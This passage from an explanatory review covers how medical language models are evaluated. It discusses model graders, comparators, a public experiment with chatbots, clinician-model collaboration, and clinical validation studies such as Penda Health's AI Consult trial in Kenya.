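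Yes-or-no questions work better than scales. Jiang and colleagues report that breaking a judgement into such questions raised the average agreement among 12 model graders by 0.45. That figure is not corrected for chance, so the true gain is probably smaller.

The team should also keep the same version of the grader throughout, choose one from a different company than the models under test, and have at least two clinicians independently grade a random sample of the same answers. The clinicians' agreement with each other is the standard the grader has to meet. *JHealthBench-L* applied this standard, and its rules also required a second grader's ranking of any tested model that shared a developer with the first grader. In a related check on 52 English cases, agreement between model graders and physicians scored 0.667 to 0.674, compared with 0.728 among physicians. That gap is small enough for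 comparing models over thousands of answers, but a model grader's score would be a poor basis for approving a single reply to a patient.

The audit of 21 graders found that a model can give the same verdict every time and still systematically prefer whichever answer comes first, so consistency is not enough reason to trust a grader. Teams that ask a grader to compare two answers should show it each pair in both orders.

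### Reading answers without a list

A rubric can only cover errors its writers thought of. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, o1 recommended measuring blood pressure on the forehead. No sensible physician would have written a criterion against that, but anyone with medical training who reads the answer will notice the error. Reading the answers can also reveal why a model went wrong. In the asthma case, the letter ChatGPT Health chose showed only that it had underestimated the attack, while its explanation showed which sign it had treated as reassuring.

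In qualitative grading, clinicians read a sample of answers and, without preset criteria, describe every problem in their own words. They then compare notes, group similar problems and look for patterns. The sample should include answers with high scores, since Farrow and colleagues' experiment showed that serious errors can leave a score unchanged.

Automated methods can do part of this, but they produce many false alarms. Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each of their 13 types of error. These criteria caught 90.6% of the invented evidence and 61.8% of the treatment errors, but the grader often rejected genuine studies, especially ones published after its training ended. They then tried a program that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for support. On 380 pairs where the rubric had given both versions the same score, the program caught about 78% of the planted errors.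 It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, but a person would have to check them.

Qualitative grading takes expert time, another team may notice different problems, and a list of worrying examples does not show how common such problems are. Even when Farrow's reviewers knew what they were looking for, the two who read each pair agreed on its importance only 69.2% of the time. A team can overcome some of these weaknesses by turning the problems it finds into criteria and counting them in a new set of answers. Counting them in the original answers would exaggerate how often they occur, because those answers suggested the criteria.

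## Compared with whom: clinicians, the model alone and people using the model

Whether a paper reports a success or a failure often depends on the comparator, meaning the person, tool or usual practice that the study compares the model with. For example, naming a relevant condition in 70% of cases would be a poor result for a family doctor, but a chatbot that did so could be much better than what people find by searching online.

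| Comparator | What the comparison can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| No help | Whether the model adds anything to unaided judgement | Most people look things up, so the benefit seems too large |
| A search engine or an existing app | Whether someone at home is better off with the model | Search results may now include an answer written by a model |
| Clinicians without references | How the model compares with what doctors remember | Doctors at work don't rely on memory alone |
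| Clinicians with their normal references | Whether the model adds to ordinary good practice | The result depends on their training and specialty |
| Usual care | Whether patients do better | Usual care differs between clinics |
| The model alone | What people gain or lose by using it | Somebody has usually written the case out neatly for the model |

### Weak, strong and irrelevant comparators

Researchers can make a model look better than it is by taking away what clinicians normally rely on. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a system that searches medical texts on skin disease and cites the passages behind its answer. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.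 But they could not use textbooks or ask colleagues for advice, and no group received guidelines or a search tool instead of CORA. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 11.8-point gain may have come from seeing any relevant reference, or from thinking about the question twice.

The gain was much smaller in a trial that let everyone keep their references. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with either their usual resources or those resources plus GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports median scores of 74% without the model and 76% with it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, which excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. The two studies used different models,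 questions and scoring, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 11.8 and 2 points comes from the references. But the trial by Goh and colleagues is more relevant to a hospital whose doctors already have good references. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* used the same design with 92 physicians, all of whom could consult sources such as UpToDate and Google.

The clinicians' level of training matters too. Suppose residents (doctors still training in a specialty) read 70% of a set of eye scans correctly, a model 78% and eye specialists 85%. A paper could truthfully report either that the model beat doctors or that doctors beat the model. Residents are a fair comparison if they would otherwise do the work, for instance on a night shift, but they can't stand in for specialists. A study that includes both should report their results separately. In the trial by Goh and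 colleagues, 24 of the 50 physicians were residents, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

Clinicians can also do badly because they see too little of the patient. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, had Google's Gemini interview Fitbit users about their real symptoms and list the likely conditions. Clinicians then read the transcripts and wrote their own lists. Gemini's list was more likely to include the diagnosis the user had received from a health professional (odds ratio 2.56). But the clinicians couldn't question or examine the users themselves. Breda and colleagues concede this and reply that Gemini also did better on the conversations clinicians considered complete enough for a diagnosis. This is good evidence that Gemini interpreted the transcripts better than the clinicians did. It doesn't justify the paper's conclusion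 that the system is superior to board-certified clinicians from interview to diagnosis, because no clinician conducted an interview.

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) has the opposite imbalance. It checked two triage tools against the urgency levels that nurses had recorded for emergency department patients. The nurses had seen the patients and their vital signs, and the tools had access to neither, so some of the tools' apparent errors may reflect missing information.

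A comparator can also be stronger than anything available in practice. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians rated answers from three models and from trained researchers, who could search all the public medical literature but not use language models. Few doctors can consult such a researcher, so a model whose answers were rated lower could still be useful on a ward.

Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) reports that its system was four times as accurate as experienced physicians on cases in which information was revealed step by step. A ratio like this leaves out whether the physicians could look things up and whether the cases fell within their specialty, so a reader should check both before repeating it.

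For a chatbot meant for the public, a comparison with specialists may be irrelevant, however well the researchers conduct it. Someone deciding whether to go to hospital tonight would otherwise rely on a search engine, a symptom-checking app, a relative or their own judgement. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* compared ChatGPT with two of these. Laypeople judged on their own how urgently a case needed care, then judged it again after using either ChatGPT or a symptom-checking app called Ada. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but barely changed with ChatGPT (54.8% before, 54.2% after). So ChatGPT was about as good as no help and worse than an existing app. The two differed most on cases that people could safely treat at home. Participants recognized 36.9% of these after using Ada, up from 13.1%, but only 8.1% after using ChatGPT, down from 16.3%.

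### Counting wins in 1,046 comparisons

In the review by Chen and colleagues, models outperformed humans in 33% of 1,046 comparisons, and the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and on the humans' training.

The 33% is the share of comparisons that models won, not an effect size. An effect size is how much better one side did, for instance by 6 percentage points, while in a count of wins a lead of 1 point and a lead of 40 points are equal. The remaining 67% can include ties as well as human wins, so humans did not necessarily beat models two times out of three.

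The number of wins also depends on the size of the studies and the definition of a win. Suppose a model would get 85% of cases right in the long run and doctors would get 80%, and many teams each test both on 30 independent cases. The model would score higher in about 63% of these studies, tie in 12% and score lower in 25%. If a win required a statistically significant difference, the model would win fewer than 10% of the time. With 3,000 cases in each study, it would win almost every time under either definition, even though its real advantage would still be 5 points.

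The overall share of comparisons that models win also depends on the mix of studies. Imagine that models win 60% of comparisons with students on exam questions and 10% of comparisons with specialists on real cases. If exam comparisons make up 46% of those published, models win 33% overall. If that share grows to 80%, models win 50% overall, even though no model has improved. A single paper can also shift the total, because testing five models against three groups of doctors can produce 15 comparisons on the same cases.

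The count is still useful for answering the blanket claim that research has shown models to be better than doctors, since most comparisons in studies published up to September 2025 did not find the model better. Readers need the individual studies to learn how large the difference was for a particular task.

### An experiment with 1,298 members of the public

Bean and colleagues' experiment is unusually informative because it compared people using a model with both the model alone and people using their normal resources. The team also preregistered the study, recording their plan in advance.

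According to the university's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), the 1,298 participants took part online and were demographically representative of British adults. The ten scenarios included a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out with friends and a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to say which conditions might be responsible and what the person should do, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

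The team randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or the control group, which used its normal resources, such as a search engine. The results for the models and their users come from the publisher's news release, Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, and those for the control group from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
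|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

People using a model were significantly worse than the control group at naming a condition and no better at deciding what to do. These comparisons matter most for someone at home.

The models alone also scored low on choosing the course of action. Even a participant who gave the model every detail and followed its advice would have made the wrong choice in more than four cases out of ten. Much of the failure on this measure therefore came from the models, whereas the failure to name conditions mostly arose when people used them.

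Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise that the high scores for the models alone were somewhat misleading, because people with experience of language models had probably written the queries. This is a good reason to treat 94.9% as a ceiling rather than the score an ordinary user should expect. Her criticism does not affect the comparison between people using the models and the control group, since both groups were ordinary members of the public.

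### Where the conversations failed

According to heise, the models mentioned at least one correct condition in 65% to 73% of the conversations, about twice the share of participants who named one in their final answer. Many participants saw a correct condition on the screen but didn't include it in their answer.

Bean and colleagues describe three problems. Users often did not know which details the model needed. Small differences in how they asked could produce very different answers. The models also mixed good and bad suggestions, which users struggled to tell apart. The team read 30 of the conversations closely and found that participants left out or misstated facts and that models gave misleading or false information.

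AAP's *Not a real doctor* gives the example of two users who asked about what was in fact a brain bleed. One was told to get medical attention immediately and the other to lie down in a quiet room. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, notes in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage* that the models sometimes fixed on a single term in a user's message. A doctor would normally ask more questions first.

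Exam scores poorly predicted how well people did when using the models. The team compared the models' accuracy on related MedQA questions with the results of people using the same models. The exam score was higher in 26 of 30 comparisons, and in some cases the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

The participants in the experiment were not ill. Real patients know things that no written scenario contains, such as how this headache compares with their last one, but they may also be frightened, confused or in pain, so it isn't clear whether they would do better or worse. The study also had many participants but only ten scenarios, so it measures how people handled those ten much more precisely than how they would handle illness in general.

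### Evidence from newer models

No team seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer models and human participants, but more recent studies have tested parts of the problem.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) examined how Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the OpenAI model then offered as "chat-latest" respond to a vague first message. Four invented patients opened with lines such as "leg sore maybe pulled it" and revealed the worrying facts later. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model recommended self-care or home treatment before the patient had answered any question. With an added instruction to ask the most important questions first, the models did this in none of 12 conversations.

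But the instruction did not reliably make the models ask the right questions. One patient was vomiting and had skipped an insulin dose, which can be fatal. Without the instruction, none of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply, and with it, only one did. The study shows that newer models can still fail to ask important questions at the start, but it can't establish how often real users would come to harm, because the patients followed a script and each conversation ran only once.

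Breda and colleagues randomly assigned 13,917 users with real symptoms to five versions of their Gemini system. One version let the user lead, much as an ordinary chatbot does, and the other four were instructed to draw out more information. Those four included the right diagnosis among their top five in roughly 72% to 78% of cases, significantly more often than the version that let the user lead. Users' failure to volunteer important details is therefore partly a design problem that developers can fix. But the researchers scored the system's list of conditions, not what users concluded from it, so the results don't bear on the people in Bean's experiment who saw the right answer and passed over it. The study also relied on users to report their own diagnoses, which only 1,228 did.

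Newer models also remain cautious when tested alone. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes a study that tested several ChatGPT models on cases including 13 suitable for treatment at home. Only a few models, including GPT-5, ever recommended self-treatment, and none of the 13 cases was judged correctly by every model in every run. Someone who followed such advice exactly would make many unnecessary visits to the doctor.

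### Clinicians who work with a model

Clinicians should be better than the public at giving a model the relevant facts and spotting its mistakes. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) is a meta-analysis of studies that compared clinicians working with and without a model. A search of four databases up to June 2025 found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies, and each of the main pooled results combines two or three of them.

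| Outcome | Studies combined | Effect of working with a model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of diagnosis or interpretation | 2 | 1.59 times as likely to be correct | 0.08 to 32.74 times |
| Combined score for diagnosis and management | 2 | 4.88 points higher | 0.65 to 9.12 points higher |
| Time taken | 3 | 0.4 minutes longer | 4.18 minutes shorter to 4.97 longer |

The accuracy result is too imprecise to be of much use. Its interval runs from clinicians with a model being right a twelfth as often as those without one to being right 33 times as often. Intervals can be this wide when a statistical method has to estimate how much studies differ from only two of them.

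The combined score improved by a statistically significant amount, but the confidence interval applies only to the average effect across studies. Wang and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new, similar study would fall. It runs from 31.65 points worse to 41.42 points better, so a hospital has little basis for predicting how its own doctors' scores would change. Results also varied among the studies that measured time, and the average difference of less than half a minute could easily be due to chance.

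Models improved documentation quality, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%. Those rates would be much worse if they counted false statements than if they counted documents with at least one error. Clinicians also make mistakes in their own notes, so an error rate needs a comparator as much as an accuracy score does. Still, at these rates, a clinician who signs a model's drafts without checking them will regularly put false information into patients' records.

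Some studies also tested the model alone, and clinicians using the model did not always outperform it. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, against 76% for physicians who used it. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have written poor prompts, held on to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial tested none of these explanations.

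Chanda and colleagues recorded each physician's answer before and after CORA's advice, so their counts show how a person using a model can do worse than the model alone.

| Before the physician saw CORA's answer | Decisions | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | 110 |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |
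| Total | 736 | 608 |

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), and the physicians' final answers were right in 82.6%. The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's errors but were wrong in 67 decisions that CORA had got right, mostly because they kept their own answer. If they had always picked the correct answer when either they or CORA had it, they would have reached 94%. A person improves on a model only by correcting more errors than they add, which is difficult when the model is right in most disagreements.

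Physicians were more likely to follow CORA's advice, right or wrong, when at least one citation seemed to support it. When CORA was right and the physician was wrong, the physician switched to the correct answer in 93 of 121 decisions with such a citation and in 17 of 50 without one. When CORA was wrong and the physician was right, the physician kept the correct answer in 8 of 23 decisions with such a citation and in 23 of 25 without one. The last two groups are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random, so something else about those questions may have misled the physicians.

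A count of correct answers also gives a skin cancer that the model missed and a doctor caught the same weight as a mislabelled rash. A hospital deciding how much to let doctors overrule a model needs to know which of its errors they catch. Chanda and colleagues therefore recommend separately reporting the cases where clinician and model disagree, especially those where the model is wrong.

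## Clinical validation: from patient records to trials with patient outcomes

Most of the studies so far tested answers to written cases, or how people interpreted those answers. Clinical validation means testing a system in actual care, with its intended users, and measuring patient outcomes. Teams usually work up to it in stages so that they find obvious faults before anyone's treatment depends on the system.

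| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | The model works on the records of former patients | Whether its output is acceptable on real, messy data | Whether staff would use the output well |
| Silent running | The model runs during live care, but staff don't see its output | How often it would raise an alarm, and whether it copes with half-finished notes | How staff would react to the alarms |
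| Supervised feasibility study | A few people use the system while a clinician watches | Whether people can use it, and any frequent danger | Rare harms, safety without the supervisor, or benefit over usual care |
| Randomized trial | Chance decides who gets the system | Whether the system changes care or health on average | Effects too small for the size of the trial, or later than its follow-up |
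| Monitoring after release | Staff track errors and outcomes in routine use | Rare harms, and changes over time | Whether the system caused a change, unless some people go without it |

Few studies test language models in live care. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows*, looked for peer-reviewed studies of language models in actual clinical use up to April 2025. They screened 288 records and kept four. In one, 2,164 outpatients dealt with either a nurse alone or a nurse supported by a chatbot, and repeated questions were much rarer with the chatbot (3.2% against 14.4%). In another, patients in group therapy who used an AI tool dropped out less often than those who used ordinary worksheets. The other two covered drafting replies to patients' messages and extracting data from records. None of the four tested whether a model's advice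 on diagnosis or drugs made patients healthier.

Four is an undercount, because the search required phrases such as "clinical use" and "original research" and the review excluded preprints. The larger review by Chen and colleagues included 19 randomized trials, but these were still only 0.4% of its studies.

### Past records: discharge summaries in London

A discharge summary tells a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what to do next. Past records are well suited to testing a model on this task, because the hospital already has both the notes and the summary a doctor wrote from them. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, researchers at a group of five hospitals in northwest London used 43 past admissions to develop their system and only 9 to test it.

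Yesil (2026) describes a far larger study at five London sites, published in *JAMA Network Open*, in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*. Practising physicians checked 645 summaries by GPT-4o mini and 649 by clinicians against the full records of patients admitted between September 2022 and September 2023. The physicians were 22.2 percentage points more likely to accept a model's summary with minor edits or none than a clinician's. They gave a potential-harm score of 3 or higher to 26.2% of the model's clinical summaries and 45.1% of the clinicians'. For the plans and requested actions, they gave such scores to 26.8% of the model's and 51.5% of the clinicians'. Yesil does not name the study's funder.

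The physicians in Yesil's study reviewed the summaries long after the patients had gone home, although the title includes the word "trial". The study shows that physicians preferred GPT-4o mini's summaries of these records, but it can't show whether a tired doctor would notice a false sentence in a fluent draft before signing it. Checking summaries against the record may also have favoured the model, because a doctor who had met the patient could have included something true that nobody had written down.

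A Dutch study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, was less favourable. Eight clinicians judged 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which ones the model had written. Total scores did not differ, but the model's summaries were less complete. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's. A hospital therefore can't assume the London result will hold for its own records and software.

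TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports on a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which 11 physicians used AI-written summaries of hospital stays in live care. The summaries had a low potential for harm, and the physicians reported less burnout and saved a little time. With so few physicians, the pilot is mainly evidence that the tool is usable.

### Silent running: AI Consult in shadow mode

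Patient records look tidier after a visit than during it, when a clinician may type the history late or order drugs before entering a diagnosis. Running a tool during visits without showing clinicians its output shows how it performs on these unfinished records.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tested AI Consult. The software reads the notes each time the clinician finishes an important field. It then shows a green light for no concerns, a yellow light for advice that the clinician may open, or a red alert that the clinician must acknowledge. For half of the clinicians, Penda ran the software in "shadow mode", which stored the alerts without displaying them.

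The stored alerts made it possible to check whether their colours corresponded to diagnostic errors. In a sample of visits from both groups, physicians found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of visits where the last alert about the diagnosis was red and in 20.5% of those where it was green. The alerts therefore identified riskier visits, but about one in five green alerts was wrong by the physicians' standard.

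Shadow mode also showed that clinicians were at first not acting on the alerts they could see. In both groups, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, so displaying the alerts had changed almost nothing. Penda then made the tool faster and began coaching the clinicians who had it. Their rate of unresolved red alerts fell to 20%, while the shadow group's stayed at about 40%.

Running a tool silently does not test whether clinicians will see its alerts and act on them, as two deaths illustrate. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat saw a clinician in the shadow group, and AI Consult raised several red alerts that nobody could see. An infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen saw a clinician who had the tool. It recommended oxygen, but the alerts were not reliably visible at that point, and Penda could not determine whether the clinician had seen them. A count of correct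 alerts would score both cases as successes. A team that runs a tool silently should also decide beforehand whether someone will read the hidden alerts in time to act on them.

### A supervised study with 98 patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), real patients talked to AMIE, a medical chatbot that Google built on its Gemini models. Google employed many of the researchers, and most of the others worked at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where the study took place. Adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. It asked about their symptoms and suggested diagnoses to discuss at the visit, and their doctor received the transcript. A physician watched every chat through a shared screen, ready to stop it.

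None of the 100 completed chats met the criteria for stopping, but with so few chats, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The supervisors intervened three times: once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE, which had treated a past operation as upcoming. The study excluded anyone who needed emergency care, was pregnant, had a mental health complaint or could only use a phone. Its safety result justifies a larger supervised study, but not releasing AMIE without supervision.

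Two patients missed their appointments, which left 98 for the analysis. AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 88 of them (90%), and its top suggestion matched it for 55 (56%). Three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output determined the final diagnosis from each patient's chart eight weeks later. But the doctor who treated the patient had received AMIE's list before the visit. For 52 patients no diagnostic test confirmed the diagnosis, so if the doctor simply accepted AMIE's suggestion, it would have appeared correct even if it was wrong.

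Other physicians, who did not know the source, rated AMIE's lists and plans about as highly overall as the doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. Since every patient used AMIE, the study can't show whether it improved the visits.

The study revealed a practical problem that a test on past records would have missed. After 50 chats, AMIE had become too slow, so the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results from the 98 patients therefore cover two different systems.

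### AI Consult in 2025: fewer errors in the notes

AI Consult has been tested further than AMIE, in two large studies in routine care. For the 2025 study, Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, and Korom and colleagues compared the two groups across almost 40,000 visits. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis, and selected the 108 physicians who graded a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians graded from the notes and did not know which clinicians had the tool.

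The reductions of 16% in diagnostic errors and 13% in treatment errors come from these physicians' grades. In absolute terms, clinicians with AI Consult made one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14. Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models grade the notes.

| Type of error | Reduction according to physicians | According to GPT-4.1 | According to o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
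| History-taking | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

The models' grades showed a larger benefit than the physicians' grades in most rows, especially for history and treatment. Korom and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because AI Consult is itself a language model that checks notes, so clinicians who use it learn to write notes that language models rate highly. By the end of the study, notes were about 600 characters long with the tool, compared with 490 without it. The physicians' grades could contain a milder form of the same bias, because a grader can easily mistake a fuller note for better care.

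The benefit also depended on encouraging clinicians to use the software. During the first month, when they had the tool but little encouragement to use it, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be due to chance. The 13% reduction comes from the following seven weeks, when colleagues coached the clinicians and Penda told each of them how they ranked at resolving red alerts. A clinic that installs the same software without the coaching should expect a smaller benefit.

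Patients whose clinician had the tool were not clearly more likely to report feeling better. When Penda phoned eight days after the visit, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. About 60% of patients did not respond, so this is weak evidence about whether the tool helped.

### A second opinion from doctors who met the patients

A physician who grades notes knows only what the clinician wrote about the patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) added graders who had examined the same patients. The Gates Foundation and the World Bank funded the study, which took place at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria.

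Community health workers, who have a three-year diploma, saw 660 patients. For each one they wrote a care plan, read a language model's comments and revised the plan if they wished. A doctor then examined the patient independently and provided all the treatment, so neither plan affected anyone's care. Afterwards the doctor rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which. Initially, a software fault always put the original plan first, so the analysis of these ratings covers only the 491 patients seen after the team fixed it.

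The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said that the model had helped them provide better care for 95%. The doctors who had met the patients saw little improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that share by 0.9 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Slightly fewer of the revised plans omitted a drug that the patient needed, but they included more unnecessary tests.

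Laboratory results provided a check independent of anyone's opinion. The model's advice removed some unnecessary malaria tests but added unnecessary tests for urinary infection and anaemia. It did not significantly increase the number of patients whose condition a test would have caught. The health workers followed about a third of the advice, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the recommendations that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

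Academic physicians who read only the notes rated the revisions much more favorably than the on-site doctors did. For 59 patients, the academic physicians judged that the revisions had reduced the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points. The on-site doctors' ratings for the same patients showed a drop of 3.6 points, which could be due to chance. The team had chosen these patients because the on-site doctors saw a high risk of harm in the original plan or a large change between the two plans, so 15.8 points is not an estimate for patients in general. The two groups' ratings can still be compared, because both groups rated the same plans.

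Much of that gap seems to have come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic physicians may have understood the long-term risks better, or the on-site doctors may have known which patients were unlikely to keep up an intensive treatment. The study can't establish which group was right, but it does show that doctors who see the patient may not share a favourable judgement based on notes, the kind of evidence behind AI Consult's 16% and 13%.

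### The randomized trial of AI Consult

The 2026 trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes. It took place at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. A statistician randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with AI Consult (52 officers) or without it (51). The trial randomized officers instead of patients because an officer who learned something from the tool would still know it when treating patients without the tool.

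The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and two physicians independently judged each reported event. The Gates Foundation funded the trial and PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the study. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

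The main analysis included 9,347 of the 9,691 patients enrolled. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. These counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly unfavourable to the tool. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool.

### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

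Adjusting for clinic can reverse a result when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics with different failure rates. In the following invented example, the tool reduces failures at both clinics.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A (mild cases) | 8 failures in 1,000 patients (0.8%) | 30 in 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Clinic B (serious cases) | 90 in 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 in 1,000 (4.0%) |
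| Both clinics | 98 in 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 in 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool looks harmful in the bottom row only because most of its patients went to the clinic that treats serious cases. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the problem.

Something similar probably happened in Kenya. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. The paper does not give the failure rate at each clinic. Its estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

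The adjusted result deserves more weight because the patients were so unevenly distributed and the study design calls for an analysis that accounts for clinics and officers. But a change from 1.08 to 0.77 after adjustment is large for a randomized trial, and readers should want to see the counts for each clinic. Randomizing officers separately within each clinic, as Penda did for the 2025 study, would probably have left less imbalance to adjust for.

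News reports can blur the distinction between a reduction in adjusted odds and a reduction in the number of failures. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% is the reduction in the adjusted odds of failure, but the actual number of failures was higher with the tool.

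### What the interval leaves open

In absolute terms, the trial's estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers conclude that any benefit is probably modest. That is true in absolute terms, but failures were rare, and the range is still compatible with a 45% reduction in the odds of failure. The trial therefore does not show that AI Consult fails to help patients.

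The team had planned for a much larger effect, a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. If the true odds ratio is 0.77, a trial with the same assumptions about clustering would need roughly 40,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hospitalization and death are even rarer, so detecting modest differences in them would take more than 100,000 patients. Trials of that size are possible. A Swedish randomized trial of AI-supported mammography (Gommers et al., *The Lancet*, January 2026) included about 106,000 women.

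The trial recorded 33 hospitalizations and deaths, none linked to the tool. The main analysis included 14 of these with AI Consult and 17 without, but the researchers warn that this does not establish that care was equally safe with and without the tool.

### Good advice that clinicians did not follow

A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424. They were neutral about 40, and rated 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 as clearly so. The panel therefore considered the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in about one red alert in 24.

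The officers fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232. The panel considered the officer's decision justified in only 284 cases. Much of the tool's potential benefit may have been lost because officers didn't fully follow its advice. But the panel worked from records, and an officer may have known that a patient couldn't afford a test or had already refused it. The Nigerian study shows that doctors who meet patients can judge a plan quite differently from those who read about it.

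### Why better notes need not mean better outcomes

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. This may not have reduced treatment failures, for several reasons.

Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. If 98 of 100 patients get better anyway, the tool can prevent a failure only in the other two.

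Two weeks is also too short to see some of the benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult flagged his fast heart rate, Njeri listened to his heart, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, Njeri would have sent him home. His cold might well have cleared up within 14 days, and the trial would then have counted the visit as a success.

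Patients' behaviour can make good care look worse. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). A patient who expected antibiotics for a virus, and rightly didn't get them, may be more likely to seek care again.

A less favourable explanation is that the notes improved more than the care. The trial found no clear difference in several decisions that researchers could count. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever of 38 °C or more when they had the tool and to 79% when they didn't. They were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or start treating it with the tool than without it. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, compared with 4 cents for running the model. However, the researchers did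 that analysis only after seeing the main results.

The officers without AI Consult may also have learned from it already. Penda's 2025 rollout ended on 18 April and the trial began on 22 April, in a network with little more than 100 clinical officers, so many officers in the comparison group had probably used the tool until a few days earlier. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians with AI Consult learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared, as the share of their visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. If those habits lasted, the comparison group also benefited from the tool, and the trial would have underestimated its effect.

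### Trials and the pace of model releases

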